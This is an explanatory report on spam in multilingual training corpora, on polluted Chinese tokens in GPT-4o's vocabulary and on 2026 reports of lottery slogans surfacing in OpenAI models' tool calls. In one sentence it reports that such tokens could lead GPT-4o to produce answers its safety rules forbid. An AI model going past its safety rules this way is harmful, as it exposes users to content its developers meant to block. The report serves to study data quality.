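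The ranking may therefore mainly reflect how well the tags cover each language. Chinese ranks last, although Zhang and colleagues found that most of the long Chinese tokens in OSCAR were adult content.

### Evidence from Asian and Arabic corpora

The clearest evidence of gambling spam outside Chinese comes from Thai. In *Mangosteen*, Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) built a Thai training set from Common Crawl and FineWeb2, a multilingual collection that its developers had already cleaned. FineWeb2 still contained pages from gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand.

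The group trained one classifier to find gambling content and another to find adult content, and ran both in the last cleaning step with a filter for personal information. That step removed 0.9 million of the 26.0 million Common Crawl documents that reached it (3.5%) and 0.8 million of the 17.9 million from FineWeb2 (4.5%). The removed documents were about one and a half times as long as the average.

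Much of the spam had probably been removed before that step. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues examined a sample of 200,000 Thai texts and found that those under 200 words were mostly low in quality or came from pornography and gambling sites, so they removed all texts that short. The 3.5% shows that some spam survived several rounds of filtering, but it is a poor measure of how much was in the raw Thai crawl.

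*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues, 2024) describes rules for removing the kinds of spam found in Japanese. The team dropped any page with more than half its characters in katakana, the script used for many product names, because such pages are often lists made for search engines. Later they blocked whole sites, including any where more than 0.1% of pages named a dating site or more than 0.5% contained banned expressions.

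Site blocking removed 6.7% of the remaining pages and 11.5% of the characters. Okazaki and colleagues knew that it would delete many harmless sites, and they also used it to exclude Wikipedia and a large web forum, so the share of adult and dating spam was probably much lower.

Figures for Indian languages need similar caution. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) reports that filtering with lists of offensive words in 17 languages cut a corpus from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens, almost 10%. HPLT's readers found pornography in 2% of Hindi documents in one release and 0–1% in the next. The collections differ, but lists of offensive words can also remove news reports and arguments.

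For Arabic, *101 Billion Arabic Words Dataset* (2024) reports filtering web addresses because machine-generated spam and adult content are prevalent in Common Crawl. Readers of 200 Arabic documents from the earlier HPLT release found no pornography and judged 9% (5–13%) unnatural.

Neither HPLT audit covered Vietnamese, Korean or Indonesian. In CCAligned, 6 of 100 Vietnamese pairs were pornographic. OSCAR has 112 MB of Vietnamese text tagged as adult, more than it has for German, but under 5 MB each for Korean and Indonesian. The Indonesian figure does not measure gambling spam of the kind Zagi and colleagues found.

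### Why the rates differ

Gambling bans probably explain some of the gambling spam in Thai and Indonesian, because they make betting sites more dependent on search results. None of these studies tests this by comparing countries, and gambling bans would not explain why Norwegian and Finnish have the highest rates of pornography in HPLT 3.0. Swedish also has 647 MB of adult-tagged text in OSCAR, more than any language except English.

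A better explanation for the Nordic languages may be that they have less ordinary text. HPLT 3.0 has 37 million Norwegian documents and 18 billion English ones. If an adult network translated a million pages into both languages and all of them ended up in the dataset, they would make up 2.6% of the Norwegian documents but less than 0.01% of the English ones. Norwegians are also wealthy customers, so translating the pages could be profitable. This is a guess, since nobody traced the pornographic documents to their sources.

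The smallest languages seem to be an exception, because spammers have little reason to write in a language with few customers online. Much of the text in those languages comes from churches and Wikipedia. In the earlier HPLT release, religious sites supplied 99% of the documents in Dyula and 96% in Fon, two West African languages. Yoruba has far more speakers, but readers of HPLT 3.0 still found little pornography (0–3%) or unnatural text (0–5%) in its documents.

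Spam can still get into small languages' data through errors in language identification, as happened with Wolof in CCAligned. The earlier HPLT release has 4.4 billion English documents and 5,679 Wolof ones. Mislabeling one English document in a million as Wolof would add 4,400 documents and nearly double the Wolof collection. Spam may be especially likely to end up in the wrong language because lists of names and keywords contain little grammar that would identify their language. Some of the text misfiled as Asturian, for example, consisted of search-engine lists of song titles.

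Measured spam rates depend at least as much on the stage at which people take the sample as on the language. Before readers checked the earlier HPLT release, its developers had removed pages from a list of adult sites, documents under 500 characters and anything with a low quality score. The readers' rates therefore apply to filtered text and can't be compared directly with a ratio from the raw crawl.

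### Is Chinese an outlier?

Raw Chinese text seems to contain several times as much pornography as raw English text. Kudugunta and colleagues found at least one string from their list of pornographic strings in 17% of Chinese pages. Luccioni and Viviano, who also counted a page after a single match, flagged 2.36% of English pages. The two word lists differ, and a broader Chinese list could explain part of the gap. But the Chinese pages had already passed other filters, which probably made the gap smaller.

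Chinese doesn't seem to have an unusual amount of spam after cleaning. In HPLT 3.0, the intervals for Chinese and English overlap on both pornography and unnatural text. In the previous release, the share of unnatural text in Chinese was high, at 25%, but Persian had the same share.

The volunteers who read single lines did not find an unusual amount of pornography in Chinese either. They marked 1 of 100 lines as pornographic in OSCAR and none in mC4. But Zhang and colleagues' audit found a lot of adult content in OSCAR and a lot of gambling content in mC4. The volunteers had no label for gambling, which may explain the difference for mC4.

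The difference for OSCAR is harder to explain. The volunteers' sample came from a November 2018 crawl, and Zhang and colleagues may have used a later release. A sample of lines also gives a short sentence the same weight as a line stuffed with thousands of keywords.

Counting common phrases can make spam look more common than it is in any language. Oepen and colleagues listed the most frequent phrases in each part of HPLT 3.0 and found betting phrases and, notably in European languages, adult phrases. Yet their readers rarely came across pornography. Spam pages repeat stock phrases word for word, while ordinary writers vary their wording, so a small amount of spam can supply many of the most common phrases.

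Zhang and colleagues' method relies on such phrases, so it might produce high ratios for other languages too. Thai and Japanese would be worth testing because they also lack spaces between words. Until someone runs the same count on them, the sevenfold difference in flagged pages better indicates how unusual Chinese is than the audit's 79.52% does.

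## What do spam phrases in a model's vocabulary reveal about its training data?

Nearly half of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are spam phrases, so advertisements for gambling and pornography must have been common in the Chinese text OpenAI used to build that vocabulary. GPT-4o itself may not have been trained on the same text, because developers sometimes build the vocabulary first, from a separate, less thoroughly cleaned sample.

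### The discovery in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4 had. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, so the next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, was able to extract the 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three of them were common enough for everyday conversation. The longest translates as "free Japanese porn video to watch".

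Zeyi Yang, the journalist who wrote that report, published a second article a few days later, which Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes at length. Yang wrote that more than 90 out of 100 phrases came from spam websites. Two of the exceptions were "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", which suggests that Chinese state media supplied some of the other text.

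Some of the spam was probably injected into legitimate websites. Yang's first report describes a search page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese pornography site, and the same site's name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. But the name presumably appeared on the spammers' own sites too, and we can't tell from a token where the copies in the training data came from.

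Language Log's post took Yang's count to mean that spam phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. Commenters were right to object, because most everyday Chinese words, however common, are too short to appear on a list of the longest tokens.

The problem seems to be worst in Chinese. Deedy Das, an investor who reads Hindi and Bengali, looked at the longest tokens in those languages and found ordinary words from the news. In Korean, one user of X saw a lot of pornography and gambling, but a commenter on Language Log thought most of the long tokens were ordinary verb forms and transliterated English. Thai has several tokens about football, including "today's football analysis". Those could come from betting sites, which are common in Thai web text, or from fans' writing.

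### Polluted tokens in nine vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues made a fuller count in 2025. Their panel of six experts, with doctorates in fields from Chinese linguistics to philosophy, wrote the definition of a polluted token and the five categories that the group later used in its audit of Common Crawl. The experts and six undergraduates then labeled GPT-4o's Chinese tokens by hand. The group labeled eight other vocabularies with the model it had trained on those hand labels. The table covers tokens of three or more Chinese characters.

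| Vocabulary | Adult | Gambling | Gaming, video and anomalous | All polluted | Share of long Chinese tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 219 | 459 | 95 | 773 | 46.6 |
| BLOOM | 8 | 0 | 110 | 118 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 1 | 13 | 34 | 48 | 1.00 |
| GLM4 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 19 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 0.17 |
| MiniCPM | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.77 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.77 |
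| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Pornography and gambling alone account for 41% of GPT-4o's roughly 1,660 long Chinese tokens. The published abstract gives a lower figure, "more than 23%", which matches a larger set of 3,920 labeled tokens, 912 of them polluted. This larger set seems to include two-character tokens. If so, only about 6% of the two-character tokens are polluted, compared with almost half of the longer ones and more than 90% of the longest hundred.

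OpenAI used the same vocabulary for o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and it describes the vocabulary of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, as an extended version. The spam phrases in all these models come from a single choice of vocabulary, made no later than May 2024, so finding them in GPT-5 is not evidence that OpenAI collected more spam for GPT-5.

GPT-4's zero is weak evidence of clean training text, which Zhang and colleagues suggest it may indicate, because the model's vocabulary comes from a collection with very little Chinese. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, estimated that 63% of that collection was computer code and only 3.2% was text in languages other than English. Yang reports that the vocabulary's longest Chinese tokens are terms such as "life cycles" and "auto-generation", which would fit comments in code. With so little Chinese text, a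 gambling slogan was unlikely to become common enough to get its own token.

The Chinese models have many long Chinese tokens, about 4,800 in Qwen's vocabulary and 10,000 in DeepSeek's. Many of the tokens the detector flagged in these models aren't spam. DeepSeek's 17 flagged tokens include "sexual disease" and "play game", and GLM4's include fragments of recipes. Qwen's vocabulary does contain some real gambling terms, including 大发快三, the lottery game from the mC4 news page.

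Low counts may also reflect how the developers made the vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen team started from GPT-4's vocabulary and added commonly used Chinese characters and words. If the team chose those words from a curated list, the vocabulary would lack spam phrases even if Qwen's training text contained many of them.

BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, allows a rare comparison between a vocabulary and its source text, because its developers built the vocabulary from part of a public training set, ROOTS. BLOOM's vocabulary has no gambling tokens, 8 adult ones and 106 anomalous ones, the same profile the audit found in ROOTS. The same group labeled both, so any consistent labeling mistakes would appear in both. Even so, the match suggests that a vocabulary is a decent guide to the kinds of spam in the text it came from.

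Spam phrases in a model's vocabulary are a much worse guide to how much spam the training data contained than to whether it contained any. Hayase and colleagues built tokenizers from known mixtures of ten languages and then tried to recover the proportions. Counting the tokens in each language gave a typical squared error about a fifth that of random guessing. A method that used the order in which the tokenizer's training algorithm created the tokens cut the error by another factor of about 100,000.

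In that method, every merge rules out some mixtures, because the merged pair must have been the most frequent at that step. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's vocabulary, for example, joined a semicolon to a line break, which is only possible if the data included a lot of code. A solver then finds the proportions that best fit all the merges. Hayase and colleagues applied the method to languages, code and types of English text, but did not try to separate spam from ordinary Chinese.

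### How position limits frequency

To estimate how often single phrases occurred, Zhang and colleagues used each token's position in the order of creation. The counts of the merged pairs can only stay level or fall as the algorithm proceeds. If token 150,000 came from a pair that occurred 900 times and token 160,000 from one that occurred 800 times, the pair behind token 155,000 must have occurred between 800 and 900 times.

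OpenAI publishes the order but not the counts. To fill the gap, Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on collections whose text they could search, and then looked for a rule that links position to frequency. Their starting point was Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The rule they fitted is slightly more general:

F = A × i^(−b)

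Here i is the token's position, F is its frequency, and A and b are fitted constants. If b is 1, token 2,000 is half as common as token 1,000. Taking logarithms gives log F = log A − b log i, which is a straight line.

The real points form a band around such a line, partly because the algorithm counts only the occurrences of a pair that earlier merges have left intact. In the toy collection of sixteen texts, 快三 occurs six times, as often as 大发, but it never becomes a token because the algorithm has already attached 快 to 大发. If 快三 also appeared alone in a few texts, it could become a token later, and its late position would make it look rare.

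Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted three lines with quantile regression, which places a line so that a chosen fraction of the points lies below it. In their example settings, about 99.9% of the points lie below the upper line and about 1% lie below the lower line. The middle line has half the points on each side and gives the single best estimate. There are also two strict limits. A token can't be more common than any of its parts or rarer than a longer token that contains it.

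To test whether lines fitted on one collection also work on another, the group mixed Chinese pages into four open training sets: the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS. They fitted upper and lower lines on each set and measured what share of the polluted tokens in the other sets fell between them. At least 96% did in the Pile, C4 and ROOTS, but only 60–69% did in Dolma, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its wider scatter of frequencies.

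Success here means only that a token fell within a band drawn to hold about 99% of the points, and the band may be wide. A harder test is the group's estimate of the total pollution in mC4, which was about one and a half times the direct count, close enough to tell a fairly clean collection from a heavily polluted one. The estimated split between categories was less accurate, and errors for a single phrase could be larger still because they don't average out.

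### The estimate of 0.5%

Zhang and colleagues chose the Chinese name of Yui Hatano, a Japanese pornographic actress, from GPT-4o's vocabulary. The five-character name is token number 185,946, near the end of the list. Three fragments of the name are also tokens, and the group judged that they come only from the full name, so there are four positions to compare.

The middle line puts the name's share at 0.000085%, less than one part in a million. To estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training text came from pages containing the name, Zhang and colleagues divided this share by the name's share of the text on such pages in Common Crawl. The result was about 0.5%, which implies that the name makes up about 0.017% of the text on those Common Crawl pages.

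If the name makes up 0.000085% of a collection of 100 million Chinese characters, it accounts for 85 characters, or 17 mentions. Where it makes up 0.017% of the text, it appears once in roughly 29,000 characters. Seventeen mentions therefore correspond to about 500,000 characters of such text, or 0.5% of the collection.

The pages mention the actress only once in every 29,000 characters. They are presumably long, perhaps lists of hundreds of videos, and the 0.5% includes all the other text on them. The estimate also depends on how often the pages mention her, and would fall to 0.25% if those that OpenAI collected did so twice as often as those in Common Crawl.

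Zhang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the token's position. They mixed pages that mention the actress into the Pile at a share of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, within 2.4% of its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the three fragments were also close to their GPT-4o positions. Shares well above or below 0.5% gave clearly different positions.

This check supports the link between position and frequency, but it isn't independent evidence for the 0.5%. The pages again came from Common Crawl, so the calculation and the check used the same density. Fewer pages that repeated the name more often would have put the token in the same position.

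The estimate of 0.5% is also a share of GPT-4o's Chinese text, whereas the check used 0.5% of the whole Pile, which is almost entirely English. A token's position depends on how common it is in the whole collection. Hayase and colleagues' list of the most common languages after English in GPT-4o's vocabulary data ends with Hindi, at 1.4%, and doesn't include Chinese. If Chinese made up at most 1.4% of the data, 0.5% of the whole collection would be over a third of the Chinese text, which is hard to believe for pages about one actress. And 0.5% of the Chinese text would be at most 0.007% of the whole, about 70 times less than in the check. GPT-4o's data differs from the Pile in many other ways, so this doesn't show which number is wrong, but the 0.5% could easily be off by a large factor.

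Zhang and colleagues also report that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite form of "hello". This ratio looks like a mistake. The greeting is token 188,633, only 1.4% further down the list, so the method should give the two almost the same frequency. The formula also multiplies each frequency by the length of the token, and because the name has five characters and the greeting has two, this accounts for a factor of 2.5. It is still remarkable that a pornographic actress's name is about as common as a polite greeting in text meant to represent Chinese.

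### Did the model learn from the same text?

All these estimates concern the text used to build the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues treat that text as a stand-in for GPT-4o's training data, but acknowledge that they cannot verify this. The main objection is that OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from a raw sample and then removed much of the spam before training the model. In that case, the vocabulary would show what OpenAI collected but reveal little about what GPT-4o learned.

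Developers sometimes build a model's vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model. They usually settle the vocabulary early but keep improving their filters for months afterwards. Earlier OpenAI models had a token for the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp" but responded to it with unrelated or bizarre answers. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere who studies such tokens, told MIT Technology Review that the username was probably common in the text used for the vocabulary but missing from the text used to train the model.

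Some models use a vocabulary that another group built from different data. Several open models, including OLMo, have reused a vocabulary built from the Pile. Meta's Llama 3 uses the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's vocabulary and adds about 28,000 of its own.

The first Llama model seems to be another mismatch. Meta reported that 82% of its training examples came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues used the vocabulary to estimate the mix, and got 11% web text and 23% books. Their method is less accurate for types of English text than for languages, but a gap this large suggests that Meta built the vocabulary from a different mix of text.

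GPT-4o often can't explain or even repeat the spam phrases in its vocabulary, which fits the objection. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining and then absent from the later stages, in which developers train a model to answer questions. The failures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The weights of gpt-oss provide some evidence that the phrases weren't all filtered out of its training data. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and training changes the numbers whenever the token occurs. If a token never occurs, a routine part of training called weight decay should shrink its numbers towards zero. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the overall size of each list. About 936 tokens had shrunk this way, and they were reserved tokens and stray bytes. None were spam phrases, and some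 of the phrases had unusually large values for non-English tokens.

This suggests that at least some of the phrases were in gpt-oss's training data, but it doesn't show how often they appeared. A commenter on Finke's post warned that many things affect the size of these numbers and that the argument assumes a particular form of weight decay. Finke also found that GPT-5 could translate some spam phrases but not others, which is hard to explain if OpenAI had removed every page that contained spam phrases.

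The phrases that the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site (correlation 0.45). GitHub hosts some spam, but it also has lists of banned words for content moderation. A model could therefore have learned a pornographic slogan from a list that someone wrote to block it. Finke points out that the correlation doesn't prove that GitHub was the source, because a phrase with many hits there may be common everywhere.

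OpenAI could settle the question by counting a few dozen of these phrases in both collections. If they were a hundred times rarer in the model's training text, the objection would be right, and the 0.5% would describe pages that OpenAI mostly discarded. OpenAI did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions before the 2024 report appeared. In its description of gpt-oss, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, but does not mention spam.

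Researchers without access to OpenAI's data could train small models with GPT-4o's vocabulary on text containing known amounts of Chinese spam, then see which amount makes the models' numbers for the spam tokens most similar to those in gpt-oss. This would give only a rough estimate, because gpt-oss is much larger and OpenAI has not published its full training recipe, but it might distinguish text with almost no spam from text with a lot.

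### Vocabularies in 2026

OpenAI seems to have kept the vocabulary well into 2026. *The Invisible Upgrade*, a newsletter article that was online by June, says that GPT-5.x and "all current OpenAI models" use it. *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer* lists seven OpenAI vocabularies, the newest of which are GPT-4o's and an extended version of it for gpt-oss. Neither source is official. There is no public confirmation of whether the GPT-6 models have a new vocabulary.

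Outsiders can't make a list like Cai's for some other developers' models. Anthropic, for example, published the vocabulary of its first Claude models but not the one it introduced with Claude 3.

A new vocabulary without spam phrases would not prove that a developer had cleaned its training text. Finke recommends leaving uncommon strings out of vocabularies, since models handle them badly. A developer could do that with a list of unwanted phrases while keeping every spam page in the training set. The model would still be trained on the same phrases, split into smaller pieces that no longer stand out in the vocabulary.

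## Does spam surface in what models write?

Spam phrases do appear in the output of OpenAI's models, usually as gibberish where other text belongs. In a 2025 test, GPT-4o failed to repeat almost half of the spam phrases in its vocabulary. From January 2026, users reported that newer models were putting Chinese lottery slogans into code and app data unrelated to gambling. OpenAI does not seem to have published a cause. The most likely explanation is that something goes wrong when the models write commands for other software, and their vocabulary then determines which gibberish appears.

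### Asking models to explain and repeat spam phrases

In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models two tasks. The first prompt asked, in Chinese, for the meaning of a phrase that is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. It suited the job because its vocabulary lacks GPT-4o's polluted tokens, so it splits the same phrases into smaller pieces. The second prompt asked the model to repeat the phrase, and only an exact copy counted as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

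| Model | Explain normal | Explain polluted | Repeat normal | Repeat polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | 35.4 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |

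GPT-4-turbo has an older vocabulary without polluted tokens, so it receives each spam phrase as several ordinary tokens. It repeated all the phrases. The phrases themselves are therefore not hard to copy, and GPT-4o's trouble must come largely from receiving them as single tokens.

The results for explaining phrases are less clear, because GPT-4-turbo also did worse on the spam phrases, by 13.9 percentage points. Some of the phrases make little sense out of context, and a refusal to explain a pornographic one would count as a wrong answer. If these difficulties lowered GPT-4o's score by about as much, they account for 14 of the 44 points it lost, and the tokens account for the other 30. This split is rough, since the two models differ in other ways.

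The test also doesn't show whether spam tokens are harder for models than other rare tokens, because Zhang and colleagues do not report matching the normal tokens to the polluted ones by length or rarity. An equally rare but harmless phrase might have caused the same trouble, as the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp" did in earlier OpenAI models.

### Under-trained tokens

An under-trained token is one that is in a model's vocabulary but appeared too rarely in training for the model to use it properly. Zhang and colleagues take the idea from Sander Land and Max Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which introduced an automated way to find such tokens from a model's internal numbers. The numbers for each token start out random. If the token hardly ever occurs in training, they never come to represent its meaning, and a prompt containing the token is a bit like a sentence with a word blacked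 out.

That explains why a model misreads such a token, but not why it would write one. When training makes the correct next token more probable, it also lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If a lottery slogan has a probability of one in a million, its score barely changes. This does no harm in ordinary text, because some sensible token is always far more probable. It could matter in an unusual context where the sensible tokens are no longer more probable or are unavailable.

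Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific account for the spam tokens. They suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but mostly absent from later training. Spam pages list many such phrases in a row, so in pretraining the model learns that one lottery phrase tends to follow another. If later training doesn't include these phrases, the model keeps that association and responds to a spam phrase in the prompt with more spam instead of an explanation.

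They call this an assumption and check it only on the mC4 news page with gambling text at both ends. But mC4 is not OpenAI's training data, and one page is no evidence about the later stages. The test scores don't help much either, because they don't separate wrong answers that contained other spam from those that didn't. If many of the wrong answers contained other spam, that would support a learned association, since a model that had never seen the phrases could not have learned which ones go together.

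In 2024, MIT Technology Review also reported that such tokens could occasionally lead GPT-4o to give answers that OpenAI's safety rules forbid.

### Lottery slogans in tool calls

Unlike the 2025 tests, which included the spam phrase in the prompt, the 2026 reports describe models producing spam phrases unprompted, most often while making a tool call. A tool call is a short command that the model writes in a fixed format to make other software do something, such as edit a file. The model has to name the tool and then supply the data, usually in JSON, a standard text format.

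All these accounts are user reports, mostly from OpenAI's developer forum, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have verified them. Several include logs, though, and the details agree well across people using different models for unrelated work.

The earliest dated report is from 23 January, in the thread *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*. It concerns a developer's phone assistant that recorded patients' details. GPT-5.2 wrote a correct command to store a caller's number and then added two unrelated Chinese characters. Other commands ended in 开元棋牌, a gambling brand, or in the Thai word for "thirty-one". When the developer had GPT-5.2 grade these outputs, it produced a seemingly endless run of invisible characters.

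A few days later the problem appeared in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 wrote that the problem had started that week and that Codex had put some of the phrases into a file. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) dates this post to 27 January. The phrases included lottery slogans and pornographic text, and appeared around the tool Codex uses to change files.

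Users then reported the fault in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced that model on 5 February, and another user in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread posted a log of the same fault from 20 February. That user was working in Japanese on a text converter. In its message to the user, the model wrote sensible text about testing, followed by a tool name, an Armenian word, a lottery slogan and a valid command to look up the date.

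A third user in the thread was running GPT-5.2-Chat. The model wrote a tool's name to the user instead of calling the tool, then added 天天中彩票网站 and similar phrases. The Chinese means "win the lottery every day website", and 天天中彩票 is a lottery brand. Another response repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server, and OpenAI charged for the output.

These phrases did not come from a page the model had just read. In a parallel post, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, the developer wrote that web search was off and that the system prompt contained no Chinese.

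Users of GPT-5.4 described the same pattern in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*. In one case, the model was supposed to update a customer's insurance details, but it printed lottery slogans and never ran the tool. In *今天用发现了广告,多个codex acp反代的模型的思考中存在*, a user of a third-party app, 船长, reported that gambling advertisements from the 5.2 and 5.3 Codex models made the app practically unusable.

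### What OpenAI said, and whether it fixed the problem

OpenAI's support account replied in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread that it could see the Chinese characters, and asked whether other models produced them too. It later asked anyone still affected to send the IDs of the failed requests. It gave no cause or fix in the thread. According to Pinheiro, OpenAI Support publicly acknowledged a problem on 24 July, after similar reports about scheduled Codex tasks. In one of these, *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a normal progress update ended with scheduling data and a lottery phrase.

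OpenAI may have fixed the problem in some models, but lottery slogans still appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*, a developer describes using the model to extract food ingredients from Spanish messages. The model was supposed to ask what food a user meant, but it sometimes added Japanese, Hebrew or a lottery slogan after the question. One output also contained what looks like the model's hidden reasoning, including the words "Need valid JSON only".

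This developer provided the closest thing to a measured rate. About 7% of roughly 55 test runs, or about four, had severe garbage. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 17%. About half of the runs had something milder, such as an extra space. The runs all used one prompt that was known to cause trouble, so they are weak evidence of how often the average user would see the fault.

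The output was always valid JSON, so the app accepted the garbage as data. The developer found no way to prevent this by changing the request, so they began rejecting any response that contained characters from a writing system the app never uses. This works for an app in Spanish and English, but it would not catch a Chinese lottery slogan in a Chinese app.

Pinheiro saw the most recent case on 16 October, when a ChatGPT notification about a conversation in Portuguese began with 彩在线, which looks like a fragment of an online lottery's name. Three characters in one notification are weak evidence that the same fault persisted, but they fit the pattern of earlier cases.

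### The garbage is not random

A model that picked tokens at random from GPT-4o's vocabulary would write one of the 773 long Chinese spam phrases about once in 260 picks, but these phrases make up a large part of the garbage in the reports. 天天中彩票 alone appears in reports about GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.6.

Zhang and colleagues' account would predict the lists of lottery brands in a single response, if the model learned from spam pages that these phrases go together. The other scripts are harder to explain this way, because a Chinese lottery page would not normally contain Armenian or Georgian.

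Some of the foreign words make sense. OpenAI's format for tool calls uses the label "commentary", and the log that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted has the Telugu word for "commentary" with the English ending "-ary" attached. 船长's log has the same hybrid in Georgian. The Armenian word in the Japanese user's log also means "commentary". In these cases, the model seems to have produced a wrong token with the right meaning.

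The developer who posted *Is ChatGPT hacked?* also found that ChatGPT could not detect a Thai phrase meaning "read the full text" when it followed the bracket 【, but could read it without the bracket. The bracket and the phrase are probably a single under-trained token, and on its own the phrase splits into tokens the model has learned. ChatGPT also treated the lottery slogans as gibberish, while Google's Gemini, which has a different vocabulary, translated them easily.

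But the vocabulary can't be the whole cause. GPT-4.1 has the same vocabulary and did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, yet the developer of the phone assistant never saw the fault when using that model. Something must have changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Bad luck or a bad rule?

A forum user guessed in *Function calls consistently produce garbage in parameters* that the model becomes uncertain and happens to pick a bad token. Models usually sample each token at random, weighted by probability, so even an improbable one occasionally comes up. The user also pointed out that a model generates one token at a time and can't go back. The model then continues from text that includes the bad token, which could explain why one slogan leads to a string of others.

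The phone assistant's developer had set the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time. Unless that setting failed, the stray characters were the most probable tokens, or the most probable among those the model was allowed to use, rather than unlucky draws.

The last possibility is a fault in the software that runs the model. When the output must follow a strict format, this software blocks every token that would break the format, a technique called constrained sampling. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account by OpenAI's Codex team, traces earlier mid-sentence language switches in answers to a bug in constrained sampling. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, and a fix was due within days. In the team's example, an English answer about code continued in sensible Korean. That is quite unlike a lottery slogan, but it shows that a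 fault outside the model can change the language it writes in.

The developer using GPT-5.6 Luna suspected a similar bug, because the garbage always came just before a closing quotation mark. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model gives a 98% probability to a single token that combines a question mark and a quotation mark, 1% to a question mark alone, and 1% to all the other tokens together. If the software wrongly blocks the combined token, it has to scale the remaining 2% up to 100%, which raises the other tokens' total probability from 1% to 50%.

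In the training text, a quotation mark right after a question mark was normally part of the combined token, so the two rarely appeared as separate tokens. Even if the model picks the question mark alone, it may therefore give the closing quotation mark a low probability. That would put garbage between the two marks, which is where this developer found it.

The same requests produced clean output through Chat Completions, an older OpenAI interface, which also suggested a software fault. But the last person to reply in *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)* had the same problem with Chat Completions, so the fault was not limited to one interface. And the phone assistant's commands were ordinary text in a format the developer had described in the prompt, so constrained sampling was probably not involved.

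Settings for tool calls may also matter. The developer who posted *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the fault after removing both settings. If a model is supposed to use a tool but is not allowed to, it might well write the call as text instead. The user who started the GPT-5.4 thread had also turned off parallel calls, but many developers do this, so it may be a coincidence.

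### Long contexts and later training

A long context (the text the model is given) may make the fault more likely, but it isn't necessary. The Japanese user in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread saw Chinese only when the context was long. Codex summarizes a conversation when the context is nearly full and continues from the summary, and Tibo reported that performance drops each time this happens. But in the user's log, the context was about 38,000 tokens, 15% of the maximum, and the prompt that set off GPT-5.6 Luna was only about 6,500 tokens.

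Another user in the thread thought that OpenAI had trained the models on polluted data at a late stage. This would contradict Zhang and colleagues, who think the phrases are missing from later training, but it would explain why GPT-4.1 was unaffected. Late training has left an odd verbal habit before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward signal in training. GPT-5.5 also had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

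Late training could spread the lottery slogans even if nobody added any spam. Developers often train a model on its own attempts at a task and reward the ones that succeed. If an attempt succeeded despite a stray slogan in a tool call, the reward would reinforce the slogan along with the rest of the attempt. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

The timing fits a software fault better. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 first noticed the phrases in one particular week. The user who started the GPT-5.4 thread had been seeing them for about a week and had changed nothing. Training does not alter a model already in use, but a company can update the software around it, or quietly replace the model, on any day. Still, a rare fault will seem sudden to whoever notices it, so a few such reports don't prove much.

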